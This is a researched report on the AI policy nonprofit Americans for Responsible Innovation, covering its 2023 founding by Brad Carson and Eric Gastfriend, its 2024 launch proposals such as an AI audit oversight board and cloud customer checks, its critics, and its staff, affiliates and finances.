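# Americans for Responsible Innovation: its founding in 2023 and growth through 2024

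## Who founded the organization, and why, in 2023

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that lobbies Congress and federal agencies for rules on artificial intelligence. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded it in 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, an entrepreneur who had run a health technology company. They announced it on March 6, 2024. Carson became its president and Gastfriend its executive director.

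### Washington after ChatGPT

AI was a minor subject in Washington until OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, recalled in remarks published by Brookings (2026) that AI "wasn't that much of a conversation in 2021", when he was new to the Senate. He heard more about it on the Armed Services Committee, as something still in the future. Then ChatGPT made it real to millions of people, and the Senate began to hold hearings. Austin Carson, who is not the Carson who founded ARI, started SeedAI, another Washington nonprofit, a year before ChatGPT. In *How Policy Changes are Effectively Implemented within the US Government*, he recalls that people told him then that AI was far too narrow a subject and that he should start a general technology nonprofit, but that they thought differently a year later.

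President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and directed federal agencies to work on AI under their existing powers. The Commerce Department then created the US AI Safety Institute within its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models and write guidance. But an executive order cannot make new law, and a later president can cancel it, as Donald Trump did with this one on January 20, 2025. More durable rules had to come from Congress, which had passed no general law on AI. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* noted on the day of ARI's launch that Congress had never passed comprehensive regulation of software or digital platforms either. In the autumn of 2023, Senate leaders were still gathering opinions at a series of meetings called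 the AI Insight Forums, so a new group had time to try to shape the first such law.

### Brad Carson

Carson represented Oklahoma's 2nd district in Congress from 2001 to 2005. He gave up the seat to run for the Senate in 2004 and lost to the Republican Tom Coburn. He then ran the Cherokee Nation's businesses and served in Iraq as a Navy intelligence officer, leading teams that investigated roadside bombs and weapons caches. Under President Obama, he was the Army's general counsel and then, from March 2014 to June 2015, its under secretary. From April 2015 to April 2016 he was acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness. He later taught at the University of Virginia. In July 2021 he became president of the University of Tulsa, and he still held that post when he and Gastfriend set up ARI.

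Carson's knowledge of how a congressional office works bears directly on lobbying. In Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI* (2026), he said that members are "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues", which is why he treats their staff as a very important audience. When an interviewer asked him in late 2025 what the government needs to keep pace with AI, he began with hiring, which echoes his personnel job. He called for looser personnel rules and pay good enough to attract first-rate engineers.

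Carson has given slightly different explanations for starting ARI. In the earliest, from the launch, he told Axios that while he was at the Army he had realized AI would revolutionize warfare, and that ChatGPT's arrival then convinced him to build a bipartisan team to advise Congress and the agencies on AI's effects on civilian life. He said "the public interest needs an advocate," and he wanted the team to come from outside Silicon Valley because he thought the technology companies had too many conflicts of interest to speak for everyone else.

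A little over a year later he sounded much less sure about the military half of that story. In a talk to AI researchers and policy people, Carson (2025), in *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, again traced his start to the Obama Pentagon, but he said AI was "not yet and maybe never" a revolution in military affairs. He granted that AI can help sift enormous amounts of intelligence but doubted that commanders could rely on it in the chaos of battle. He compared the camera-guided drones in Ukraine to a new form of artillery and called the enthusiasm "a bit of a fad". The summary of an undated podcast, Audible's *Brad Carson*, describes a similar view, that AI will shorten the time between finding a target and striking it but war will remain a human activity. He may have changed his mind after the launch, or Axios may have compressed a more careful remark, since "revolutionize" is the reporter's word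 and not part of the quotation.

Carson's Army years explain his interest better than they explain the timing. He left the Pentagon in 2016 and spent the next seven years on other things. The change by 2023 was ChatGPT, which came out while he was running a university. In the late 2025 interview, which appears in Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, the host asked what had motivated him to launch ARI. This time he named both higher education and the Defense Department as places where he had seen how far new technology would change the world. He also cited social media as a warning, saying people increasingly doubt that it has done more good than harm, above all for the young. He did not mention ChatGPT's release. According to Roll Call, Carson expects AI to alter how students learn and how professors teach and do research, and perhaps what a degree is worth.

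Carson also worried because of what had happened in his old constituency. In the 2025 talk, he described how light manufacturing left the rural district for Mexico, then Vietnam and China, and how opioids and methamphetamine followed. He said he knew of no example of people thriving without work, and he asked what democracy would mean in a society where most people had no meaningful work.

He made all of these statements after the founding, and the later ones are weak evidence of what he thought in 2023. They do show that his views on AI risk are hard to classify. In a course on terrorism at Virginia, he asked students why terrorists so seldom use biological or chemical weapons, and he would like people who fear AI-made weapons to study that question first. But he also wants AI developers to test whether their models could help someone make such weapons. He argued to Roll Call that the everyday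 harms and the extreme ones should be considered together. In his view, algorithmic discrimination and students' reliance on chatbots to think for them weaken the institutions that would one day have to deal with "misaligned" AI, meaning systems whose goals differ from what people intended.

### Eric Gastfriend

Gastfriend came from business. He graduated from Brown University in 2010 with a degree in international relations and spent three years as general manager of Happy Cloud, a cloud gaming startup. According to Vator's *Today's Entrepreneur* (2019), he oversaw software development there and licensed the technology to publishers such as Warner Bros. He earned an MBA from Harvard in 2015. The next year he founded DynamiCare Health in Boston with his father, David Gastfriend, a psychiatrist who specializes in addiction. The company runs a digital platform that helps people monitor and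 reduce their use of drugs, alcohol and tobacco. According to Idealist's *DynamiCare Health*, the company raised more than $4 million from investors and $3 million in grants and prizes, and its users include treatment programs, research institutions and health plans.

Eric Gastfriend moved quickly from work on addiction to AI policy. His speaker biography for a 2023 conference, Behavioral Health Tech's *Eric Gastfriend, MBA*, still described him as managing DynamiCare's strategy, operations and fundraising. According to ARI's tax return, he worked 40 hours a week for the new organization in the last four months of that year. He kept a seat on DynamiCare's board, according to ARI's page *Eric Gastfriend*.

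Axios's launch story described him in parentheses as "an effective altruist," as it did Carson as "a Democrat." Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their time and money, and the movement's donors fund a good deal of the research and advocacy on AI risk. The label makes his career move to AI easier to understand, but it is the reporter's, and Axios did not say what he had done in the movement.

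There is little sign that Gastfriend worked on AI risk earlier. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale dangers, has a short profile of him from his time as an MBA student. The profile, *Eric Gastfriend*, lists no role for him there. *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today*, a paper of his that the institute published in November 2015, tests a famous 1961 claim about the growth of science. Using figures on doctorates, patents and published papers, he found that the yearly number of new PhDs had doubled roughly every 18 years since 1961. If scientists earn the degree at 27 and die at 80, nine in ten of those who ever lived were still alive. The paper mentions machine learning once, as an example of how one field feeds another, and ends by saying that such growth has "far-reaching implications, both good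 and bad, for the future of humanity". It shows an interest in how fast technology advances, but does not amount to a record in AI safety.

Carson and Gastfriend (2024) gave their reasons in the launch announcement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*. They describe themselves as a former member of Congress and a health technology founder who see AI as "dual-use", meaning it can be used for harm as well as good. They wanted the government to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while leaving American companies room to compete.

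### The choice of a 501(c)(4)

ARI is a 501(c)(4), a status that matters because the group intends to lobby. Section 501(c) of the US tax code exempts many kinds of nonprofit from income tax. Donors to charities, which fall under 501(c)(3), can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange the law limits how much charities can lobby. A charity must either keep lobbying to an insubstantial part of its activities, a standard with no fixed figure, or choose a formula that caps its lobbying spending at 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission in a year, plus smaller shares of anything above that, up to a maximum of $1 million. It may not support or oppose candidates for office.

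A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, can lobby for its cause without a fixed limit. It can also take some part in elections, as long as this is not its main activity. But donors cannot deduct their gifts. Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, a profile in a nonprofit database, accordingly lists the group as ineligible for tax-deductible gifts.

Lobbying here means only attempts to influence specific legislation, by approaching legislators or by urging the public to do so. Charities are free to publish research and to answer a committee's written request for advice. Austin Carson's *Written Comments* shows that SeedAI, a 501(c)(3), sent its views on shared AI infrastructure to the second of the Senate's Insight Forums. But a charity must limit how much it spends pressing for votes on bills. If ARI had been a charity under the formula and had spent $500,000 in a year, no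 more than $100,000 of that could have gone to lobbying.

For founders who wanted to change federal law, then, the choice was nearly obvious. But it made fundraising harder, because foundations and donor-advised funds can give to charities much more easily. According to Axios, founders Carson and Gastfriend provided the seed money themselves. In 2024, ARI's leaders added a charity, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI).

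### What existed at the end of 2023

ARI's first Form 990, the annual return in which a US nonprofit reports its finances, pay and board, covers September 1 to December 31, 2023. The full data, republished on the website Siviq, show a Delaware corporation with a Washington address, no employees and two volunteers. Gastfriend was the only listed director and officer, and he took no pay. Carson is not listed, although ARI counts him as co-founder and president, so he probably took formal office later. Under the conflict-of-interest policy in the return, the board decides how to handle a conflict and the person with the conflict does not vote. Because Gastfriend was the only director, nobody could have voted on a conflict of his.

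ARI raised far more in 2023 than it spent. It received $500,100 in gifts and $1,573 in interest and similar income. It recorded $23,064 in spending, including $17,284 on outside services, $4,995 on its website, and the rest on office costs and computing. It still owed $18,020 at the end of December, so only about $5,000 had left its accounts. Just $30 of the year's spending counted as program work, the category for a nonprofit's mission. The return describes a program of building relationships with elected officials and other policymakers, but Gastfriend signed it on April 10, 2025, when that work was well under way. In 2023, ARI had one man working full time. The public copy of the return withholds donors' names, so it does not show whether the two founders gave the whole half-million dollars.

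*Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), dates the group's founding to "late 2023". Some biographies of Carson give 2024 because they count from the public launch. The return and Cause IQ both give 2023 as the year of formation. The return does not give the day of incorporation, but a new organization's first tax year normally begins when it legally comes into being, which points to September 1, 2023, or close to it. If so, ARI was about two months old when Biden signed his executive order, so the founders cannot have created it in response, though its proposals later built on the order's approach.

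For most of ARI's first two years, its president, Brad Carson, had another full-time job in another state, as president of the University of Tulsa. On May 6, 2025, he announced that he would leave the university to become president and chief executive of both ARI and CRI. His departure was to take effect on May 31 (University of Tulsa, 2025). *University of Tulsa President Brad Carson announces plan to step down* (Johnson, 2025) reprints his letter to the university in full. In it, Carson called AI "the most important issue confronting the world today" and predicted that governments would settle the norms for it within a few years. His other reason for leaving was that he thought his work at the university had reached a natural end. He planned to keep living in Tulsa.

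## The March 2024 launch: mission, proposals and place among AI policy groups

ARI introduced itself on March 6, 2024. Carson and Gastfriend posted a short announcement on the group's website that described its mission in general terms. They also gave Axios five specific proposals that were not in the announcement.

### Mission and principles

Carson and Gastfriend wrote that ARI would help policymakers develop "a thoughtful governance framework for rapidly advancing technologies" that protects the public while innovation continues. They divided the work into three areas. The first, current harms, included election interference and algorithmic bias, in which automated decisions treat some groups of people unfairly. The second, national security, included export controls and American competitiveness. The third, emerging risks, covered threats that "have only begun to appear" and could change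 unpredictably as AI improves. They gave no example of such a threat, but *Our Priorities*, ARI's current agenda, does. It calls for developers to test whether advanced models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and for companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen their orders.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ten Principles for AI Policy*, an undated page that may be later than the launch, gives a clearer view of the thinking behind the mission. Five of the principles aim to make government better at handling AI. They call for it to build "regulatory muscle" (people, institutions, processes and laws), hire more AI experts, adopt AI carefully itself, regulate systems according to their risk, and guard against regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. Three more concern the economy and America's position in the world.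 They call for keeping the lead over China and Russia, counteracting market concentration, and accepting economic change while reducing the harm to workers who lose out. The last two are to navigate uncertainty and to move quickly.

ARI asks policymakers to suspend judgment between forecasts that range from stagnation to "hypergrowth", yet it also wants Congress to act soon because a technology becomes harder to steer the longer lawmakers wait. It proposes to reconcile these positions by strengthening the government's ability to regulate AI. A government with more AI experts is better off under any forecast, and it can practice now on existing harms such as nonconsensual deepfakes. This argument works well for staff and budgets but less well for a rule that applies only to dangerous models, since whoever writes the rule has to guess which abilities will turn out to be dangerous.

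There is a similar tension between hiring experts and avoiding regulatory capture. ARI acknowledges that most of the expertise is in industry, so the quickest way to staff an agency is to recruit from the companies it will oversee. ARI also prefers voluntary measures "when possible", such as government purchasing and technical standards, but some of its proposals would do little unless the law required them.

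### Borrowing from other industries

According to Axios, ARI wanted to refute Silicon Valley's complaint that Washington does not know how to regulate its products. Carson replied that government has dealt with dangerous industries before. It treats drugs, airplanes, banks and nuclear plants differently because they are different, he said, but "the regulatory toolkit of government is adaptable". By this reasoning, Congress could take a tool that works elsewhere and adapt it to AI, much as President Biden's executive order had relied on existing agencies.

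This argument is about competence and does not show that any particular rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Carson's point about drugs and airplanes can also be used against the proposals, because a tool succeeds in one industry partly because of conditions there that AI may lack. Each of the five proposals therefore needs its own justification.

### The audit board

ARI's first proposal was an AI Auditing Oversight Board, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Companies that sell shares to the American public must hire outside firms to audit their accounts, and these auditors have a reason to be lenient because the companies pay them. Congress created the PCAOB to oversee the auditors in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal.

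*Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains the arrangement. The PCAOB is a nonprofit corporation that registers audit firms, sets standards for their audits, inspects their work and punishes misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and budget. A separate private body writes the accounting rules that companies follow. ARI was not alone in proposing a similar board for AI. NTIA's report came out three weeks after ARI's launch, and commenters had suggested such boards to the agency.

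To see what such a board could do, suppose a developer called Northgate claims its new model will not help anyone grow a dangerous virus, and hires an audit firm called Hale to confirm this. Hale gets two weeks with the public version of the model, and Northgate picks the test questions. Hale also earns far more from consulting for Northgate than from the audit. Hale finds no problems, and Northgate advertises that its model has passed an independent audit. A customer or a senator has no way to tell this audit from a thorough one.

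With an oversight board, Hale would have to register before it could sell audits. The board's standards might require auditors to write their own questions, read the developer's internal test results and try the model with its safeguards switched off. They might also forbid an auditor to consult for the company it audits. When inspectors later checked Hale's files, they would find the borrowed questions and the consulting fees, and the board could fine the firm or bar it from auditing. The board's job would be to make auditors' approvals reliable. It would not rule on whether Northgate's model was safe, and it could not stop the release.

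The analogy is weak in two places. First, securities law requires public companies to hire an auditor, but Northgate did so voluntarily, and in 2024 no federal law required AI developers to undergo an outside safety audit. If audits stayed optional, a careless developer could skip them. Second, accountants work from detailed rules about what counts as revenue or debt, but there is no agreed test that proves a model cannot help with a virus, so an auditor who finds no problem may have asked the wrong questions.

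Nearly two years after the launch, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The paper proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that could withstand attempts to deceive the auditor. Continuous checks have no close equivalent in a yearly audit of accounts, because a developer can change its model the week after the auditors leave, while last year's figures stay the same.

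The PCAOB has also proved politically vulnerable. In 2025, a House committee drafted a measure to defund the board and give its work to the SEC, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA monitoring proposed changes to public company auditing oversight*. The board survived, and by May 2026 it was asking the public what its priorities should be, under leaders the Trump administration had put in place that February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026).

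ARI still borrows from financial regulation. Its 2026 blueprint for federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, combines standards and outside assurance with confidential reports to the government. Developers would report every quarter on how far AI was automating their own research, and report any material change within four business days, the same deadline public companies generally have for telling investors about major events.

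### The other four proposals

The second proposal is more money for NIST, which was already working on AI, so it is not really a borrowed tool. NIST is a measurement agency that writes standards and guidance companies may adopt, and it cannot punish a company that ignores them. More funding would not give it legal powers, although Axios wrote that it would likely make NIST the leading federal AI regulator. The better case for the proposal is that any regulator will need reliable tests, as will the auditors in the Northgate example, and NIST is a sensible place to develop them.

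Five days after ARI's launch, the White House asked Congress for $50 million for the AI Safety Institute at NIST. The request was urgent because the Commerce Department faced budget cuts that year. *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, another Washington advocacy group, welcomed the sum and called for more. But a bigger budget could not secure the institute's future, because the department had created it by administrative decision and could abolish it the same way. The group's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* pointed out this danger. In 2025 the department reworked the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. ARI now asks Congress to write that center into law.

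The third idea was an AI Suppliers Group, a US-led club of democracies that would coordinate the AI supply chain. It was modeled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which dates from the Cold War. That group's member governments agree on guidelines for nuclear exports, and each applies them through its own laws. In the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the Energy Department handles exports of technology and assistance, the commission handles equipment and material, and the Commerce Department handles goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses.

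The comparison works best for advanced chips and the machines that make them, because only a few companies in a few countries can produce them. It works less well for trained models, which are files that people can copy. Uranium also has few uses, while the same chips can serve a hospital, a film studio or an army. The Nuclear Suppliers Group includes Russia and China, whereas a club of democracies would leave out large buyers with the money to look elsewhere. TechNet, a technology industry association, made this point about a later US export rule that capped chip sales to countries such as Brazil, India and the United Arab Emirates. It predicted that these countries would develop other sources that China could also use. Yet TechNet also argued that the United States should not control chip exports alone, which supports some kind of suppliers group.

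"Know your customer" rules come from banking. A bank must verify who its customers are, learn enough about their business to spot suspicious transactions, and report those transactions to the government. ARI wanted similar checks to limit who could train AI models on American cloud computing services. Without such checks, a foreign company that cannot legally buy advanced chips may be able to rent them in an American data center.

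Here ARI was backing an existing government plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, is a proposed rule that would make cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. It grew out of an order that President Trump signed on his last full day in office in 2021. According to a law firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), providers would also have to report when foreign customers trained large AI models, and the commerce secretary could restrict customers from particular countries.

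Industry groups objected to the plan's definitions. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, argued that the rule's term for a cloud service could cover almost anything online that lets users enter information, including ordinary file storage. The comparison with banks also has a more basic weakness, because a bank can see the amount and destination of each payment, while a cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses but often not what the customer is computing. A determined buyer can also rent through a front company or spread the work over several providers.

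The last proposal, incident databases, comes from cybersecurity, where companies and researchers report break-ins and software flaws so that others can protect themselves. An AI version would collect cases in which systems caused harm or behaved in dangerous and unexpected ways. This is the cheapest of the five ideas and probably the easiest to defend, but deciding what to count is difficult. A break-in has a fairly clear definition, and a software flaw usually has a fix. Neither is true of a chatbot that gives bad medical advice once in a thousand conversations, so it is hard to say which of its errors belong in a database. ARI now specifies that reporting should be voluntary, which fits its principles but allows the companies with the most to hide to report nothing.

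ARI's current agenda still includes funding for NIST, customer checks by cloud providers and an incident database. It no longer includes the suppliers group or the audit board, although the 2026 blueprint keeps the idea of outside assurance.

### ARI's claim to a niche

Axios wrote that ARI filled "a new niche" by offering a comprehensive set of shortcuts to AI rules without representing either industry or a political party. Carson and Gastfriend made a similar claim in their announcement, calling their approach broad and bipartisan and their voice independent. They said that individuals, rather than industry, would fund the group. ARI has since changed the pledge on its website, which now rules out money from for-profit corporations and non-US entities, so American foundations could still fund it.

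ARI's breadth set it apart more than its independence and bipartisanship did. The Center for AI Policy also called itself nonpartisan, but it devoted itself to catastrophic risks, as *Release* explains. A month after ARI's launch, the center published a complete draft law in *Model Legislation* (2024), with permits for advanced AI, hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The center's executive director, Green-Lowe, defended the emergency powers in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, pointing out that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. This program was much more demanding than ARI's, because a developer that needs a permit has to satisfy the government before it goes ahead, while ARI's audit board would only have made sure that private auditors did their work properly.

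The Center for AI Safety Action Fund had more in common with ARI. It is also a 501(c)(4) and describes its purpose as keeping American leadership in AI and protecting against national security threats. Its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, which dates from after early 2024, includes stronger export controls, coordination of the chip supply chain with other countries, and customer checks for providers of advanced models. The list goes further on hardware than ARI's launch proposals, with a registry of advanced chips and a mechanism to disable chips in unauthorized countries, but it does not include bias in automated decisions.

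NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, opposed most of this. In its comments on the cloud rule, NetChoice (2024) asked for voluntary identity checks, with closer attention to high-risk foreign customers. It also asked the government to enforce existing laws rather than create new ones for AI.

ARI did stand between the safety groups and industry, but in March 2024 its mission was broader than its proposals. None of the five proposals was aimed specifically at algorithmic bias or election interference, the two current harms that Carson and Gastfriend had named, though audits and incident reports could catch some bias. The suppliers group and the customer checks were national security measures. ARI's agenda has since broadened to match its mission, and now includes limits on deceptive AI content in federal elections and a duty to disclose when a chatbot is posing as a person.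 Carson went further in his 2025 talk, arguing that policymakers had fixated on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, while older predictive systems already influenced credit and policing and often did no better than human judgment.

### The case against new AI rules

Carl Szabo, NetChoice's vice president and general counsel, argued against new AI rules in the association's comments of April 22, 2024. The comments addressed the government's cloud rule, but several of his objections also apply to ARI's proposals. "We do not need an 'FDA for AI,'" he wrote. In his view, AI development depends on rapid experiments, and technical criteria for risky models could become an approval process that deters investment. He argued that almost any model could be misused, so the government should pursue actual malicious conduct. He also warned that new rules would overlap with consumer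 protection and antidiscrimination laws, which already apply to AI, and that identity checks would drive customers to foreign cloud companies.

Two weeks after ARI's launch, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that AI needed a national framework based instead on the approach Congress took to the internet in the 1990s (*Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, 2024). Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit that campaigned against AI regulation, rejected industrial comparisons altogether. It called AI "a process, not an object" and compared regulating it to regulating statistics. It argued that the law should punish fraud whatever tool the criminal used.

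ARI's principles contain a partial reply. The group agrees that "AI" covers too many kinds of software for a single set of rules, so it would sort systems by risk and use voluntary measures where they suffice. It also shares the Alliance's fear of regulatory capture. But it argues that doing nothing could hurt industry too, because a crisis could destroy public confidence and lead to much harsher rules. Two years later, Carson responded directly to the internet comparison, in which Thierer treats the 1990s as a model. In 1996 Congress passed Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Carson (2026), in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, told senators that critics rightly blame the law for "enabling unchecked harms" and asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI.

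The Alliance's objection is strong against a license for all AI, but ARI did not propose one. It is weaker against rules for chips, cloud accounts and audit firms, which are not much like statistics. Punishment after the fact also suits fraud better than a disaster that no court could repair, which is why governments inspect airplanes before they fly. Szabo's warning about foreign competitors is harder to dismiss, and ARI shares the worry. It writes in its ten principles that the United States must not over-regulate and fall behind, and should lead its allies in setting common rules. If those allies adopted the same customer checks, perhaps through the suppliers group, customers would have fewer places to go to avoid them, but getting the allies to agree would take years of diplomacy.

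### From Washington to the states

All five launch proposals called for action by the federal government. In its principles, ARI warned that without leadership from Congress, the states would create a costly "patchwork" of rules. Congress did not provide that leadership, and states including California and New York passed their own laws on advanced AI. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the federal government has opposed state efforts to regulate the most advanced models. ARI now opposes federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state ones, unless it comes with strong federal safeguards.

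In September 2026 the group launched a program to lobby on AI in all 50 states. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, announced that a dozen new staff would support it, starting with two hires. Carson said that the states "can no longer be treated as a secondary front" because industry was already investing heavily there. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced that July, could prevent states from adopting some of ARI's oldest ideas. According to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort*, the bill would stop states from imposing substantive duties on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits and incident reporting.

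## Staff, legal structure and money in 2024

At the end of 2023, ARI had no employees. During 2024 it employed eight people, rented an office and spent about $2.6 million. Its 2024 Form 990, which Siviq republishes, lists the hours and pay of its leaders and senior staff.

### The senior staff

Gastfriend worked full time as executive director and earned $260,860, including benefits. Carson, who was still running the University of Tulsa, worked ten hours a week as ARI's unpaid president. Douglass Calidas, senior vice president of government affairs, was the highest-paid employee, at $463,054. According to Siviq, ARI's top pay was higher than that of 94 percent of similar nonprofits.

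ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists Calidas's earlier Senate jobs as chief of staff, legislative director and senior economic adviser to Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and chief counsel to Joe Manchin of West Virginia, then also a Democrat. Calidas had also been an investigator for the Senate Finance Committee. A chief of staff runs a senator's office and has a large say in which bills and visitors get attention. Carson regards congressional staff as a very important audience, so this was probably the experience ARI most wanted from the hire.

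Satya Thallam joined in May with the same title as Calidas, after working at the White House budget office during the first Trump administration and for a Senate committee. Thallam was paid $268,711 for eight months at most. At that rate, a full year's salary would have been about $398,000 before benefits, compared with $438,631 for Calidas. Adam Pastrich, who became chief of staff in June, earned $102,711.

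These four people account for about $1.1 million of the $1.35 million that ARI spent on pay, benefits and payroll taxes. The other four employees shared $167,221 in wages, so most of them must have been junior, part-time or late arrivals. According to the return, an outside expert compared ARI's pay with that of similar nonprofits, and the board approved the recommended ranges. The latest such review was in April 2025, after ARI had paid the 2024 salaries.

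### Two boards and the bipartisan claim

ARI calls itself bipartisan. At the launch, Axios reported "Republicans and libertarians on the group's board", but it cannot have meant the board that legally controls ARI. Gastfriend was the only director at the end of 2023. The 2024 return lists only Gastfriend, Carson and Thomas Adelson, who joined as treasurer in December. A Form 990 must list everyone who was a director at any time in the year, so no one else served as a director and left during 2024. In March, the governing board was either Gastfriend alone or Gastfriend and Carson, who is a Democrat.

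Axios must have meant the advisory board, which it described in the same story. The two members it named were Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and Diane Rinaldo, who was acting head of the telecommunications agency NTIA during the first Trump administration. Rinaldo's career supports the Republican part of the description, but Axios did not say who the libertarians were. Advisers can influence a group's thinking, but they do not approve its budget or choose its executives. Carson said they were there to "show that our approach has broad support across the political spectrum".

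Thallam's hiring is better evidence of bipartisanship. From May, ARI had one senior lobbyist with a background in Democratic Senate offices and another who had served under Trump, with equal titles and fairly similar pay. Washington lobbying shops often pair people this way because a Republican office is more likely to trust someone it already knows. So by the middle of 2024, ARI could reasonably call its lobbying team bipartisan. The claim is harder to support for its leadership, since the president was a former Democratic congressman and no director had a known Republican background.

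The larger board corrected a weakness from 2023, when a conflict of interest involving Gastfriend would have left nobody to vote. The return lists two of the three directors as independent, a term the tax authority uses mainly for directors who take no pay from the organization and have no significant business with it. Carson could therefore count as independent even though he had co-founded ARI, ran it and helped fund it.

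### The charity and the PAC

In 2024 ARI's leaders set up two more bodies. The first was CRI, the charity, which the IRS recognized in July, according to Holdings' *Center For Responsible Innovation Ltd*. CRI's first Form 990, also on Siviq, lists no employees and no pay. Carson worked five hours a week as its president and treasurer, and Gastfriend and Pastrich each worked one hour a week in the same jobs they held at ARI.

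CRI's three directors were Carson, Jennifer Bennett and Terence Hagans. Only Carson was also an ARI director, so neither board controlled the other, and the two returns do not report the groups as related organizations. But the groups had the same president, executive director and chief of staff.

CRI took in $4,631,047 in 2024, nearly as much as ARI, and most of it came from a few large donors. New charities report how much of their support comes from gifts above 2 percent of the total. For CRI that threshold was about $92,600, and donors who gave more than that provided at least $3.5 million. By the tax authority's formula, only 26 percent of CRI's money counted as broad public support. A public charity usually needs one third, but a new one has five years before it must meet that test, so CRI had time to find more donors.

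Almost all of CRI's spending was a single grant of $935,000 to the Aspen Institute, a nonprofit that has long run conferences for members of Congress. CRI gave the grant's purpose as "general support" on its return, but also reported that it reviewed Aspen's proposal and attended the events the money paid for, to check that they were suitable for a charity to fund. It did not name the events. They may have been Aspen's congressional conferences, since CRI describes its own program as nonpartisan education for policymakers on AI. CRI still had $500,000 in unpaid bills at the end of December, most of which must have been part of the Aspen grant because its other expenses came to only $19,332.

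A grant like this could help ARI without being lobbying. A senator who has spent two days learning about AI at a conference is better informed when a lobbyist calls about a bill. CRI reported no lobbying in 2024.

The last body was a political action committee (PAC). As a corporation, ARI cannot give its own money to federal candidates, but it can sponsor a PAC that collects voluntary gifts from individuals and passes them on. ProPublica's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Ltd. Political Action Committee (ARI PAC)* dates the registration to December 11, 2024, five weeks after the election, so the PAC played no part in that year's races. ARI reported no campaign activity on its own return.

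### The 2024 accounts

In 2024, ARI recorded $5,244,469 in income and $2,592,128 in spending, a surplus of about $2.65 million. ARI uses accrual accounting, so it counts a gift as income when the donor makes a firm promise, even if the money arrives later. At the end of December, donors still owed ARI $3,100,000.

Without those pledges, income was $2,144,469 and ARI ran a deficit of $447,659. A small investment loss brought the total shortfall to about $448,000. ARI covered it with money raised in 2023, and its unrestricted reserves fell from $478,609 to $30,427. The accounts list the unpaid pledges as restricted, a term that covers limits on when a gift can be used as well as what it can be used for.

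| | ARI | CRI |
|---|---|---|
| Income in 2024 | $5,244,469 | $4,631,047 |
| Spending in 2024 | $2,592,128 | $954,332 |
| Cash and savings at year end | $265,428 | $2,566,432 |
| Unpaid pledges at year end | $3,100,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Unrestricted reserves at year end | $30,427 | $2,176,715 |

ARI's cash would have lasted about five weeks at its average spending rate for the year, and probably less at the higher rate it had reached by December. It also owed $173,390 in bills and accrued expenses and $110,283 to CRI, slightly more in total than its cash. ARI therefore needed the next pledged payment to arrive on time, though large donors rarely break a written pledge.

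CRI had more than $2.5 million in the bank, but it could not simply give this to ARI for lobbying. A charity may pay a 501(c)(4) to do research or education, but it must ensure that the money is used for charitable purposes and within the limits on lobbying. ARI, which could lobby freely, was therefore short of cash even though the two organizations together were well funded.

ARI's $110,283 debt to CRI is puzzling because ARI employed all the staff, including the two who also worked for CRI, so one would expect CRI to owe ARI for their time. Neither return gives a reason for the debt. A donor may have sent a gift meant for CRI to ARI's account, or CRI may have advanced money for shared costs.

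About 80 percent of ARI's spending went to its programs, 15 percent to management and 4 percent to fundraising. Of the program spending, $1,361,479 (65 percent) went to advocacy and lobbying, apparently including the fees of outside lobbying firms. Another $542,431 (26 percent) went to policy research, and $179,970 (9 percent) went to communications and work with allied groups.

The line between ARI's research and advocacy is not very clear. ARI's description of its research program includes advising policymakers and their staff, and developing material to advance its own agenda. An analyst who explains export controls to a Senate aide could reasonably record the hour as either research or advocacy. The spending split is still a fair guide to ARI's priorities. ARI focused mainly on talking to the government, and it spent about three times as much on research as on reaching a wider audience.

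### From the founders' money to foundations

ARI's account of its funding changed several times in its first years. In October 2023, Gastfriend told Semafor that he was paying for the whole project himself. The article, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, also quoted a job listing in which ARI said it planned to "become one of the major players influencing AI policy". By the launch in March 2024, Carson was also a source of the seed money, and the founders said that individuals, not industry, would fund the group.

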